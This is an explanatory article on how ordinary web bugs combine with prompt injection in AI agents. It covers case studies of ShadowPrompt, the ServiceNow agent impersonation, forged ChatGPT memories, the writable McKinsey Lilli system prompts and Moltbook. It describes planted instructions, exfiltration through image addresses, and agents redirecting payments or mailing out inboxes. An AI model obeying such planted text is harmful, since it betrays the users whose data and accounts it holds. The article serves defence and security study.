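# How ordinary software bugs combine with the weaknesses of AI agents

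## Agents, planted instructions and the common kinds of software bug

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so the text it produces causes actions such as fetching a web page, running a command or sending a message. Agents usually act with the permissions of the person they work for, but much of what they read comes from other people: web pages, emails, shared documents, the output of other programs. They also run inside ordinary software, which has kinds of bugs that programmers knew about long before language models existed. Security researchers have documented cases in which such a bug and a weakness of the model combined to allow harm that neither could have caused alone. Those cases depend on how an agent handles text and what an attacker gains by writing some of it.

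### From a request to a reply

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether it will rain on Saturday's street market. The application around the model already has a system prompt, the standing text that sets out how the model should behave and which tools it may request. According to *Define tools*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, the interface to its Claude models builds this prompt from the tool definitions and the developer's instructions. The application puts the person's question, called the user message, after the system prompt and sends both to the model.

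The model has no information about this market, so it produces a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and gives it an input. Here the tool fetches web pages, and the input is the address of the market's website. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, so the application reads the tool call, fetches the page and adds the retrieved text to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which finds the town and the opening hours there and produces a second tool call, this time to a weather service. The forecast comes back as a tool result. In the last round the model calls no tool and replies that it will be dry until four o'clock. OpenAI's *Function calling* documents the same loop for the GPT models, in which the application sends the tool definitions, the question, the tool call and the tool's output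 back to the model together.

Because the application carries out every tool call, programmers can put a check between the call and the action. For example, the application could block certain web addresses or ask the user before sending an email. Such a check is a system-level control, meaning that code, permissions or the network enforce it regardless of the model's output.

### Why the model sees one stream of text

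Developers write a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user, assistant or tool. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, explains that software flattens this list into one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) before the model receives the conversation. The software also inserts special marker tokens to show where each message starts or stops. Each model learns its markers in training, and two models built on the same base may use different ones. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

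A message's role does not always indicate who wrote its text. In the loop Anthropic describes, tool results return to the model in a message with the user role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, describes the user role as carrying both what people type and "a catch-all for data" that OpenAI wants the model to have.

The market's web page and the user's question are parts of the same sequence, and the model only predicts what comes next. Nothing makes it treat the page as information and the question as a request. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concluded that current models do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

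AI developers train models to respect the boundary instead. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks system messages above developers' messages and developers' messages above users', and it gives tool output no authority unless a higher-ranking message grants it some. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes one way to teach this ranking. Each training exercise contains a simple rule in a high-ranking message, such as "answer only yes or no", and a lower-ranking message meant to make the model break it. A short program checks whether the reply followed the rule, and the model gets a reward if it did.

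The training raised the score of a version of GPT-5 Mini from 0.84 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect, on an internal test of conflicts between system and user messages, but its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. *ASIDE* (2025) directly measures how well models separate instructions from data. It uses 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs and adds an unrelated instruction to each pair, sometimes in the instruction and sometimes in the data. A model scores well if it follows the added instruction in the first case and does not in the second. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking largely from how a text sounds, even when its label identifies a different speaker. Training therefore produces a habit that is stronger in some models than in others, and an attacker can look for cases where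 it fails.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing, such as a customer who tries to persuade a car dealer's chatbot to sell a car for a dollar. The damage is usually limited to what that customer could already reach through the chatbot, but that may be a lot if the developer has connected it to internal systems.

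Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect kind in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that a model that looks things up will read text published by strangers, so an attacker can plant instructions where the model is likely to find them, without touching the victim's conversation. Until then, they noted, people had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test applications of their own, and argued that processing retrieved text is comparable to running code from an unknown source. One consequence they foresaw was an email assistant that reads a message containing instructions, looks up private data and emails it out.

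In their survey *Agentic AI Security*, Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) distinguish direct from indirect planted instructions by who the attacker is. The attacker is the user in the direct kind, and whoever owns or supplies the outside material in the indirect kind. In the street market example, the indirect attacker could be the person who runs the market's website or anyone who can post a comment there. David C describes a recruiter whose software asks a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so. According to Microsoft (2025), any source that an attacker can influence can carry planted instructions, including emails, shared documents and the data that a tool returns.

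A planted instruction may also arrive in the user's own message, for example when the user copies an article into the conversation without noticing an instruction at the end. The attacker wrote the instruction, but under OpenAI's ranking, unquoted text in a user's message carries the user's authority. The company says the model should ask before it acts on anything in a message that looks out of place.

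A model weakness is a tendency of the model itself to act wrongly. The most important one is following planted instructions, which combines with much older software bugs.

### The ordinary bugs

Some of these bugs defeat the rule that browsers use to keep websites apart. A page's origin is the combination of its scheme (http or https), host name and port (a number that distinguishes the services on one machine). A script from one origin cannot normally read pages from another, so a news site in one tab cannot read the bank statement in the next.

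*Cross-site scripting* (XSS) lets an attacker's script run inside someone else's web page. If a site displays visitors' comments without neutralising any code in them, a script left in a comment will run in every reader's browser with the site's origin, as if it were the site's own code. Sites usually fix this by converting comments into a form that browsers display but do not run.

*Cross-site request forgery* (CSRF) makes a signed-in user's browser send a request that the user never intended. Browsers can attach the user's login cookie to a request even when a different site's page triggered it, so the site receiving the request may treat it as the user's own. Sites guard against this by requiring a secret value that only their own pages contain, or by checking the origin of the request.

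In *server-side request forgery* (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to fetch an address of the attacker's choice, which may be inside a company network that outsiders cannot reach. Programmers fix the flaw by restricting which addresses the server can contact. Both kinds of forgery turn a program into a confused deputy, which uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

*SQL injection* attacks databases, which take commands in a language called SQL. A careless program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, and the database then runs any SQL the visitor included. David C explains that parameterised queries remove the cause of the problem by keeping the visitor's input separate from the command, so the database can never interpret it as an instruction. A model has no such separate channel for input, so David C expects that prompt injection may never have as complete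 a fix.

*Command injection* is the same mistake made with a command shell, the program through which an operating system takes typed commands. If a program inserts input into a shell command, the shell can run parts of that input as commands. It is safer to start the required program directly and pass it the input as a plain value. Databases, command shells and browser pages are all sinks, components that act on the text they receive, and an agent's output can end up in any of them.

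*Broken access control* means that a system fails to check whether a user is allowed to do what they are trying to do. A hotel has this problem if its receptionist confirms that someone is a guest and then gives them the key to any room they name. The fix is to check the user's permissions on every request, on the server, where the user cannot skip the check.

*Misconfiguration* means that sound software has unsafe settings, such as an unchanged factory password, a test service open to the whole internet, or an account with far more rights than its job requires. Correcting the setting often fixes the problem without any change to the code, but manufacturers can prevent many such cases by shipping safer defaults.

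### Allowlists and content security policy

An allowlist specifies what a program may accept or contact, and the program refuses everything else. A server that fetches addresses can have an allowlist of hosts, and an agent can have one of commands it may run without asking. The protection depends on what each entry permits in practice. If a listed website lets anyone publish pages, the program can receive content from anyone. If the website forwards requests, the program can reach sites that aren't on the list.

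A content security policy (CSP) is an allowlist that a website sends to the browser along with a page. It can specify which origins the page may load scripts, images and other material from, and which origins its scripts may connect to. Sites use it as a second line of defence against XSS, since a strict policy stops the browser from running a script that an attacker has inserted.

The policy also limits where data can go. To show an image, a browser must request it from a server, and the address in a request can carry information. In an example from OpenAI, an assistant looking up a tax credit puts the user's income and social security number in a web address and opens it, which gives both to whoever runs the site. Any way for data an agent has read to reach an outsider is an exit route, and a good policy closes several at once. But it restricts only the destination, so if an approved origin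 offers a service that strangers can use to collect or forward data, the browser will allow the request.

### How the industry labels flaws

A reported flaw in a product may receive a number in *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (CVE), a public catalogue. Each CVE number consists of a year and a serial number, and identifies one flaw in particular software. CVE-2025-32711, for example, is a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that Chhabra and colleagues cite as a critical threat. A separate catalogue, *Common Weakness Enumeration* (CWE), numbers the kinds of flaw. XSS is CWE-79, SQL injection is CWE-89, and prompt injection has its own entry, CWE-1427. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) uses CWE to match the risks of language models to older web bugs.

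The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The person scoring a flaw answers a fixed set of questions: whether an attacker can reach it over a network, how difficult the attack is, whether the attack requires an account or some action by the victim, and how badly it affects the system's secrecy, integrity and availability. A formula converts the answers into a score. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical.

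### Alignment, robustness and system security

Suppose the assistant from the first example reads the market's web page and then forwards the user's private emails to a stranger. People might call this a failure of alignment, robustness or security, but these terms mean different things. Alignment concerns the model's goals. Robustness is how reliably the model keeps to its task when someone tries to divert it. System security concerns what the agent can do, which in this case includes whether it could open the mailbox and whether anything checked its tool call before the message went out.

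Even careful documents conflate misaligned goals with poor robustness. OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists an assistant that obeys malicious instructions hidden in a website under "Misaligned goals", beside one that misunderstands a request to tidy the desktop and deletes every file. Five months later, in its work on ranking instructions, OpenAI treated obedience to planted text as a matter of robustness. The second usage is clearer, because a model whose only goal is to help its user may still mistake planted text for the user's instructions, and a model with bad goals might be very hard to divert from them.

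Systems that use the same model can differ in how secure they are. OpenAI suggests that an agent and its user agree on a scope for each task, including the permitted tools and a maximum cost, and record it in a form that the platform can enforce. A spending limit written only in the prompt holds only as long as the model follows it. If the payment service also rejects any charge above the limit, an attacker who has completely taken over the model can spend up to the limit but not beyond it.

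## What it means for a bug and a model weakness to combine

A bug and a model weakness combine when a harm needs at least one ordinary bug and at least one action by the model. Suppose a shop's website uses a model to summarise customers' reviews. The site neutralises any code in the reviews but displays the model's summary unchanged. An attacker posts a review containing instructions, and the model follows them and writes a script into the summary. The script then runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page.

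A bug and a model weakness combine to cause harm if removing either the bug or the model would prevent it. If the site fixed the bug by neutralising code in summaries too, customers would see some odd text, but no script would run. If the site kept the bug but removed the model, there would be no summary to carry the script, and the reviews are already safe to display.

The tests only work on a specific harm. An XSS bug in a webmail site may let an attacker read the victim's inbox without any agent. If the victim also has an agent that follows instructions on that page and can reach their bank, the same bug may let the attacker steal money from the bank account, and that theft depends on the agent.

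The definition requires the model to act, but the action need not be a mistake. In AutoJack, a published case that depends on what a computer trusts locally, the model may do nothing wrong. Asking whether the harm would have happened without the agent is therefore a different test from asking whether a model that always recognised planted instructions would have prevented it.

### Cases that fail one of the tests

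Some flaws in agent software have nothing to do with a model. *Breaking the Paperclip* (Layani, 2026) describes three that Oasis Security found in Paperclip, an open-source program for running teams of AI agents. The worst, CVE-2026-41679, has the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. New users could approve their own administrative credentials, and Paperclip checked permissions less strictly for importing a set of agents than for creating one. Because an agent's settings can name a command to run, these two errors let a stranger run commands on the server. The second flaw (8.3) left several routes into the program without access checks. The third (9.6) let a malicious web page act as the administrator of a copy running on a developer's own machine, because Paperclip trusted every request that seemed to come from that machine.

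*Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the developers now require full administrator rights for such imports and check host names in local mode. Attackers can exploit the flaws without hijacking a model, because Paperclip runs the command named in a settings file. Layani nonetheless places the flaws in a pattern of agents that "can be hijacked by a single manipulated input".

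Another Paperclip flaw is harder to classify. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-41208* (2026), anyone who controlled an agent's credential could make the server run commands before version 2026.416.0. An attacker who steals the credential can do this without a model. If planted instructions make the agent use its own credential this way, the bug combines with a model weakness. The tests therefore apply to each attack route separately, because the same bug can be exploited in several ways.

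Prompt injection can also do harm without any bug, as in David C's example of the doctored CV, where the software around the model works as designed. It is harder to tell whether there is a bug when an agent has broad permissions. An email assistant has to read and send email, so those permissions are not a bug. If it can also delete the company's backups, which none of its tasks require, somebody has misconfigured it.

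Using AI as a hacking tool is also different, because the agent belongs to the attacker and does what the attacker wants. The victim may not use AI at all. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate category, and *LLM agents security duality* (2026) likewise separates the security of agents from their use in attack and defence.

| Case | If someone fixes the bug | If the victim has no agent |
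|---|---|---|
| Combination | Harm stops | Harm stops |
| Ordinary bug in agent software | Harm stops | Harm remains |
| Prompt injection that needs no bug | There is no bug to fix | Harm stops |
| AI as a hacking tool against a bug | Harm stops | Harm remains |

Combinations make up a small share of the flaws in AI software. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,888 recorded flaws in 230 open-source components. Five researchers traced how an attacker would exploit each flaw and found 41 that could be exploited only if a language model acted. Another 75 were in software built around language models but could be exploited without the model acting. In an older collection of 1,229 flaws, only 11 needed the model. One of the others was in a widely used Hugging Face library, where loading a malicious model file could run an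 attacker's code.

Of the 41, 51.2% were rated critical, a much larger share than among the 75. This may be partly because about half of the 41 let an attacker get the software to run code that the model had written, and flaws that allow this tend to get high severity scores whatever their cause.

### The confused deputy

Security researchers called part of this problem the "confused deputy" decades before AI agents existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could tell a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, which file to write debugging output to. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. That directory also held the billing records. When a customer named the billing file as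 the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

Hardy pointed out that the code for writing the output was correct when it was written. It became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a way to switch between them, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority.

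Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

An agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It may hold permissions from its user and from the company that runs it, and it takes the names of files, accounts and addresses from text that other people wrote. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three agent toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payments. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a particular call, with its amount or recipient, is allowed. In a test with a simulated shop,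 LangChain carried out a tool call that redirected the shop's income to an attacker's account. A separate program that checked the account against an approved list refused the same call.

Mellafe Zuvic does not call this a vulnerability in the toolkits, because they are designed to leave such checks to the developers who use them. A developer who adds a payment tool without the check repeats Tymshare's mistake, since the code was safe until the agent gained the new authority.

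An agent differs from Hardy's compiler because it interprets what it reads, so someone who has never used the agent can influence which action it takes. The compiler treated the file name only as a name, and the person who supplied it was the one running the compiler. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), the confusion in the older cases is about whom the program is serving, while with an agent it is about what the user intended.

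That makes the right decision much harder to compute. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that deleting a file can be routine tidying or sabotage, depending on who asked for it and why. To tell them apart, a checker would need to know which input led to the action, where that input came from and whether the action serves the user's task. The framework assumes ideal functions that supply these answers, because nobody can read them directly from a neural network. David C concludes that programmers can fix a classical confused deputy but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should limit what it can do when it is confused.

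Capabilities still help, because an agent without one for the billing file cannot overwrite it, whatever the agent reads. But an agent that needs to read the user's inbox and send mail must hold capabilities for both, and planted instructions can make it mail out the inbox's contents. *DelegateGuard* (2026) tries to reduce this risk for agents that pass work to other agents. It ties each capability to a holder, a purpose and a set of permitted sinks, and prevents an agent from passing on more authority than it received.

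### Why some links matter more than others

MITRE's *Chains and Composites* distinguishes two ways for weaknesses to combine. In a chain, one weakness creates the conditions for the next. In a composite, several weaknesses must be present at the same time, and removing any one of them prevents the attack. MITRE lists CSRF as a composite, and one of its components is the confused deputy, which MITRE calls "unintended proxy". A defender can also stop a chain by breaking a single link, provided the harm depends on every link.

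Attackers, however, need only one working chain, and a system may contain many. Imagine an office assistant with three:

- Instructions in an email make the model put private data in the address of an image, and the application loads the image from an outsider's server.
- Instructions on a web page do the same.
- Instructions on a web page make the model produce a file name that exploits a command injection bug.

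Fixing the command injection ends one of the three chains, and blocking images from unknown servers ends two. A model that never followed planted instructions would end all three, which is the main advantage of improving the model.

Training usually makes a model less likely to follow planted instructions but doesn't eliminate the risk. If a model follows a planted instruction in 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a text that fails once may keep failing, but an attacker who can see the failures can also improve the text. The success rate depends heavily on the model. In tests that Mellafe Zuvic reports, 12 cheaper models attempted the forbidden action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models, one of which never attempted it.

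A check on each tool call may be part of even more chains than the model's response to planted text is. Mellafe Zuvic notes that a model whose training an attacker has corrupted produces the same kind of tool call as one that reads a malicious email, so the same check can stop both. The check does not cover text that the model shows to a user, so it would not have protected the shop's customers from the script in the summary. It can also contain ordinary bugs. The spending limit in Mellafe Zuvic's own prototype accepted a value that was not a number until testing exposed the mistake.

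How a defender keeps the model's output from reaching the bug also matters. One flaw that Ma and colleagues studied let model-written SQL create files through LlamaIndex. An AI repair tool tried to fix it by searching the SQL for dangerous words, which blocked harmless queries containing those words. The developers instead made the database refuse the dangerous operation, however the model worded the query.

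### Four places for the bug

A bug *before the model* lets an attacker's text reach the agent or gives that text more authority than it should have. For example, a website open in one browser tab could send messages to an assistant as though the user had typed them.

*After the model*, the bug is in a sink that acts on the model's output without proper checks. Examples include the shop's summary page and, in general, LLM-mediated web attacks, in which the model's output exploits an old kind of web bug. At least 34 of the 41 flaws in Ma and colleagues' collection are of this kind. The software ran code or database queries that the model had written, or displayed or processed its output unsafely. Their definition makes this result more likely because it starts from what happens to a model's output.

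A bug *in the authority the agent holds* is an overly broad permission or misplaced trust that lets the agent access more than its task requires. It may be harmless for years, until something diverts the agent from its task.

A bug *on the way out* lets data leave the system. One example is an allowlist entry for a site where anyone can collect what visitors send. An attack may use bugs in several of these places.

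Other schemes group weaknesses by the part of the agent they affect. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) uses four layers: perception, brain, action and interaction. Of the 85 research papers it reviews, 66% dealt with perception, which includes prompt injection, and only 4.7% with action, which includes tool misuse and code injection. Researchers have thus written far more about how attackers mislead models than about the software that acts on the models' output.

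### Hybrid threats and promptware

In *Prompt Injection 2.0*, McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025) call combinations of bugs and model weaknesses "hybrid threats". They classify attacks by how the malicious text arrives, what form it takes and how it spreads. The forms include attacks through images or sound, and hybrid threats such as prompt injection combined with XSS, CSRF or SQL injection.

Their account identifies a real gap, since many older defences check what users type but not what a model writes. Parameterised queries, for example, offer little protection if the model writes the whole query. But instructions hidden in an image could also exploit an XSS bug, so a hybrid is not a form in the same sense as an image.

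McHugh and colleagues also argue that hybrid attacks systematically evade traditional controls. Their main example, a flaw in the chat website of the Chinese company DeepSeek, supports a narrower claim, because it was ordinary XSS with a standard fix. The site displayed the model's output without neutralising the code in it. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that few studies measure how often hybrid attacks succeed in practice. They work for Preamble, which holds a patent on one of the defences they recommend.

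Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, focus on what attackers do after the model has read their text. They define "promptware" as prompts that behave like malware, and describe seven stages:

1. Initial access: the attacker's text reaches the model.
2. Privilege escalation: the model does something that its training or instructions forbid.
3. Reconnaissance: the model finds out what it can reach.
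4. Persistence: the instructions survive into later sessions.
5. Command and control: the attacker sends new instructions.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other programs or people.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals data, runs code or causes other harm.

Brodt and colleagues applied the stages to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 reached four stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 later ones. No attack went beyond five. The researchers selected prominent cases, so the results show what attacks have become possible, not how common they are. They also found many defences against the first two stages, but only three against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance.

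The stages are less useful for deciding which flaw to repair. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can skip some stages, so blocking one may not stop an attack the way cutting a necessary link does. Their scheme uses "privilege" to mean the model's willingness to act, so it has no stage for an agent that simply has too many permissions. Their definition also excludes traditional exploits that do not begin with a prompt. Their table lists XSS as the outcome of the DeepSeek attack, although XSS was also the bug that made the attack possible.

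## Bugs that let an attacker speak to the agent as its user or owner

Developers train models to give the system prompt and the user's messages more authority than text from tools. But the model cannot check who wrote a message, so it relies on the surrounding software to label each piece of text as system prompt, user message or tool output.

A bug in that software can put an attacker's words into a trusted channel. Suppose an office assistant receives a request to send last month's invoices to a new accountant. A well-trained model should ignore the request if it appears on a web page but carry it out if it appears in the user's message. Training the model to follow the ranking of channels more strictly doesn't help when the software labels the attacker's text as the user's, and may make the model more likely to obey the forged request.

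### A website that could write as the user

Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome adds a sidebar assistant that can read pages and act on websites for the user. In March 2026 Koi Security, which monitors browser extensions for businesses, disclosed a flaw called ShadowPrompt that let any website send the assistant a prompt as though the user had typed it. The victim only had to visit a page. The extension had more than three million users.

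The attack needed two bugs. The extension accepted prompts from web pages to run a demonstration for new users, and its allowlist admitted every subdomain of claude.ai. One subdomain hosted an outdated component from Arkose Labs for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. The component had an XSS bug, so an attacker could run a script with that subdomain's origin and pass a prompt to the extension. The Hacker News explains that the prompt then appeared in the sidebar as a legitimate request simply because it came from an allowed domain.

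Koi Security demonstrated that an attacker could steal a token that gave lasting access to a Google account's email, files and contacts. It says an attacker could also have exported the user's conversations with Claude or sent emails in the user's name. It reports no attacks on real users.

Without the extension, the XSS bug would have let an attacker run a script on a CAPTCHA subdomain, but the browser's same-origin policy would have stopped that script from accessing Gmail. Even a model that always recognised instructions planted in web pages would not have prevented the theft, because it would have received this instruction as if the user had written it.

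Koi Security reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and on 15 January 2026 Anthropic released a fix that makes the extension accept prompts only from the exact address of the main site. Version 1.0.41 includes the fix. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later because the CAPTCHA bug still endangered people with older versions. Arkose Labs fixed that bug on 19 February. Repairing only the CAPTCHA would have stopped ShadowPrompt, but the next XSS bug on any claude.ai subdomain would have allowed the same attack.

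### An impostor who could answer the agent's questions

ServiceNow makes software that large organisations use for tasks such as handling support tickets and ordering equipment. Employees can reach its chatbot from other programs, such as Slack. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that an outsider who knew an employee's email address could use the chatbot as that employee.

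The flaw, CVE-2025-12420, came from two mistakes in components that ServiceNow had added for AI agents. Every customer's copy contained the same secret credential, and anyone who had it could link themselves to an existing account by giving that account's email address, without a password or second proof of identity.

AppOmni considers the risk from these two mistakes alone "relatively minimal". An impostor could write to a human support worker in a colleague's name, but could not read any reply. The agents made the impersonation far more useful, because the same interface could start any active agent that the impersonated person was allowed to use, even one the company had not made available in the chatbot. ServiceNow gave all customers of its AI agents application an agent that could create records in any table of the database. In a test, Costello posed as an administrator, had this agent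 create an account with full administrator rights, and then logged in to it.

ServiceNow had set the agent's tool to ask for confirmation before each change. Costello could not see the requests but approved both changes anyway, still impersonating the administrator. Asking for confirmation guards against a model misunderstanding its user, but it guards against an impostor only if the request reaches the real person by a separate route, such as their phone.

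The model did nothing wrong, since it followed an apparent administrator's instructions and asked before acting. Being better at recognizing planted text would have made no difference. GCVE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-12420*, lists the weakness as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which describes the agent's excessive powers better than it describes the impersonation.

ServiceNow repaired the flaw on 30 October 2025, a week after AppOmni reported it, by changing the credentials and removing the powerful agent. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. AppOmni calls these changes "point-in-time fixes", because customers can build agents that are just as powerful. It recommends switching off unused agents and requiring a second proof of identity before linking accounts. AppOmni describes the flaw as the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet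 found, but it sells protection for ServiceNow's agents and offers no comparison with other flaws.

### Forged memories

ChatGPT can save details about a user, such as preferences and current projects, and use them in later conversations. In October 2025 LayerX, a browser security company, reported that a CSRF bug let a malicious page write to this memory. The victim had to be signed in to ChatGPT and follow a link to the page. The forged details then applied in any browser and on any computer where the victim used the account.

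A forged write to an assistant's memory can change what the model does weeks later in an unrelated conversation, whereas one to an ordinary profile page might change a delivery address or a password. The application presents the forged note as something saved from the user's own conversations, so little in the model's input indicates that it is forged.

In LayerX's demonstration, a user asked ChatGPT to write some code, and the forged memory led it to include instructions for downloading more code from the attacker's server. LayerX calls this remote code execution, but the user would still have had to run the program. LayerX also writes that ChatGPT "will be compelled to execute these instructions", but elsewhere accepts that ChatGPT might block some attempts or show a mild warning. In the demonstration, ChatGPT gave only a brief warning that was easy to miss. LayerX reported the flaw to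 OpenAI and withheld the technical details. Its account doesn't mention a fix or a reply from OpenAI.

### The owner's standing instructions

A system prompt normally has more authority than anything a user types, so an attacker who can edit it can give the agent instructions with its owner's authority. This was the most unusual danger of a flaw in Lilli, an internal assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its more than 43,000 employees. They use it to search the firm's research and discuss client work.

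In March 2026, the security startup CodeWall reported in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* that its AI-driven tester had gained read and write access to the database of the platform, Lilli, within two hours. Lilli had more than 200 documented endpoints (addresses to which programs send requests), and 22 of them required no login. One of those 22 had an SQL injection bug. Its code kept the values in a request separate from the SQL command, as it should, but inserted the field names directly into the command.

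The same database contained Lilli's system prompts. CodeWall writes that an attacker could have rewritten them to distort the advice consultants received, remove restrictions or make Lilli put confidential information in its answers. CodeWall does not say that it changed any. Some press accounts refer to 95 writable system prompts, a phrase The Stack quotes from Rajat Rai, a security director at another company. CodeWall itself counted 95 "configs" for 12 types of model, in a category that covers both prompts and other settings.

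McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability. Its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) says that the firm fixed it within hours, and that an investigation with an outside forensics company found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized person had accessed client data. McKinsey also said that the underlying files were stored separately and were never at risk, according to Ig.technology.

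CodeWall, by contrast, lists 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files as accessible. Security commentator Edward Kiledjian argues in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026) that the two accounts could both be true, because CodeWall emphasises what an attacker could have reached, while McKinsey describes what its investigators found had been accessed. CodeWall published no screenshots or other evidence for its totals, so they may count database rows rather than records it retrieved. Kiledjian also rejects CodeWall's statement that a rewritten prompt "leaves no log trail", because a company that logs database changes might notice the rewrite. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey's staff corrected the post before publication, which makes serious invention less likely but does not verify the numbers.

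Several people who examined the case considered it an ordinary security failure. D'Angelo argues in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that a familiar series of web bugs provided the way in and that AI only increased the damage they could do. Kiledjian calls it a conventional failure "on a platform that happens to run AI workloads". They are right about the exposed data, since an attacker could have read the chat messages with the model switched off.

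Rewriting the prompts is a different harm because it would need both the SQL injection and a model that follows the changed prompt. D'Angelo similarly notes that an attacker who can alter a model's instructions doesn't have to trick it. On the public evidence, CodeWall demonstrated an ordinary bug and identified a way to combine it with the model's behavior that nobody is known to have used.

A model could hardly detect a planted system prompt, because it gets its owner's instructions from the system prompt. McKinsey patched the endpoints that allowed access without a login. D'Angelo and Kiledjian recommend protecting the prompts too, by managing them as controlled configuration instead of ordinary database entries and monitoring them for changes.

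### Posts and instruction files on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and comment. In early 2026 the cloud security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database was open to the public. The website's code included a database key that anyone could read. This is normal for the database service Moltbook used, as long as access rules limit what the key can do, but Moltbook had not set those rules. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the key gave access to the credentials of 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which contained passwords for other services.

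Moltbook's first repairs stopped outsiders from reading the sensitive tables but still let them edit posts. Wiz confirmed this by changing a live post. Moltbook blocked such edits 13 minutes after Wiz discovered the problem, and completed the repairs a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact. Wiz warns that an attacker could have planted instructions in posts that thousands of agents read, but it does not report any agent acting on an edited post.

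The credentials exposed in Moltbook's database gave control of an agent's Moltbook account. An outsider could use them to post under the agent's name, which might mislead other agents, but not to give orders to the program on its owner's computer. The title of the first press report, 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*, suggests more control than the credentials gave.

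An edited post still reaches other agents as text from a third party, so a model that always recognised planted instructions would ignore those in the post. Attackers could also plant instructions without any bug, by posting under their own names. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an assessment that counted 506 prompt injection attempts on Moltbook in 72 hours, 60 of them duplicates from one account. The open database also let attackers publish text under someone else's name and change a post after somebody had checked it.

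Moltbook had another channel with much more authority. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how owners joined by telling their agents to read a file on the site and follow its instructions. That file told the agents to fetch a second file every four hours or more and follow that too. Anyone who controlled the second file could therefore give the agents instructions that their owners had told them to follow. Willison warned that this could happen if attackers compromised the site. Wiz does not say that the open database gave access to the file.

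Some evidence suggests that agents treated the two channels differently. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) analysed 1.3 million Moltbook posts from a 40-day period and found that agents ignored general guidance, such as advice to stay on topic, until it became an explicit step in the checklist they carried out. The study did not test malicious instructions, but it suggests that an attacker would gain more from changing one line of the checklist than from editing many posts. A model trained to distrust posts would have no reason to reject a step in a checklist that its owner had told it to follow.

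### Copilot in Excel

Much less is known about CVE-2026-26144, an XSS bug in Excel that Microsoft fixed on 10 March 2026. Microsoft (2026) explains the danger in one sentence, saying that an attacker could "potentially cause Copilot Agent mode to exfiltrate data via unintended network egress" without the victim clicking on anything. Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant, and network egress is traffic leaving the computer or network. The person who found the bug is anonymous.

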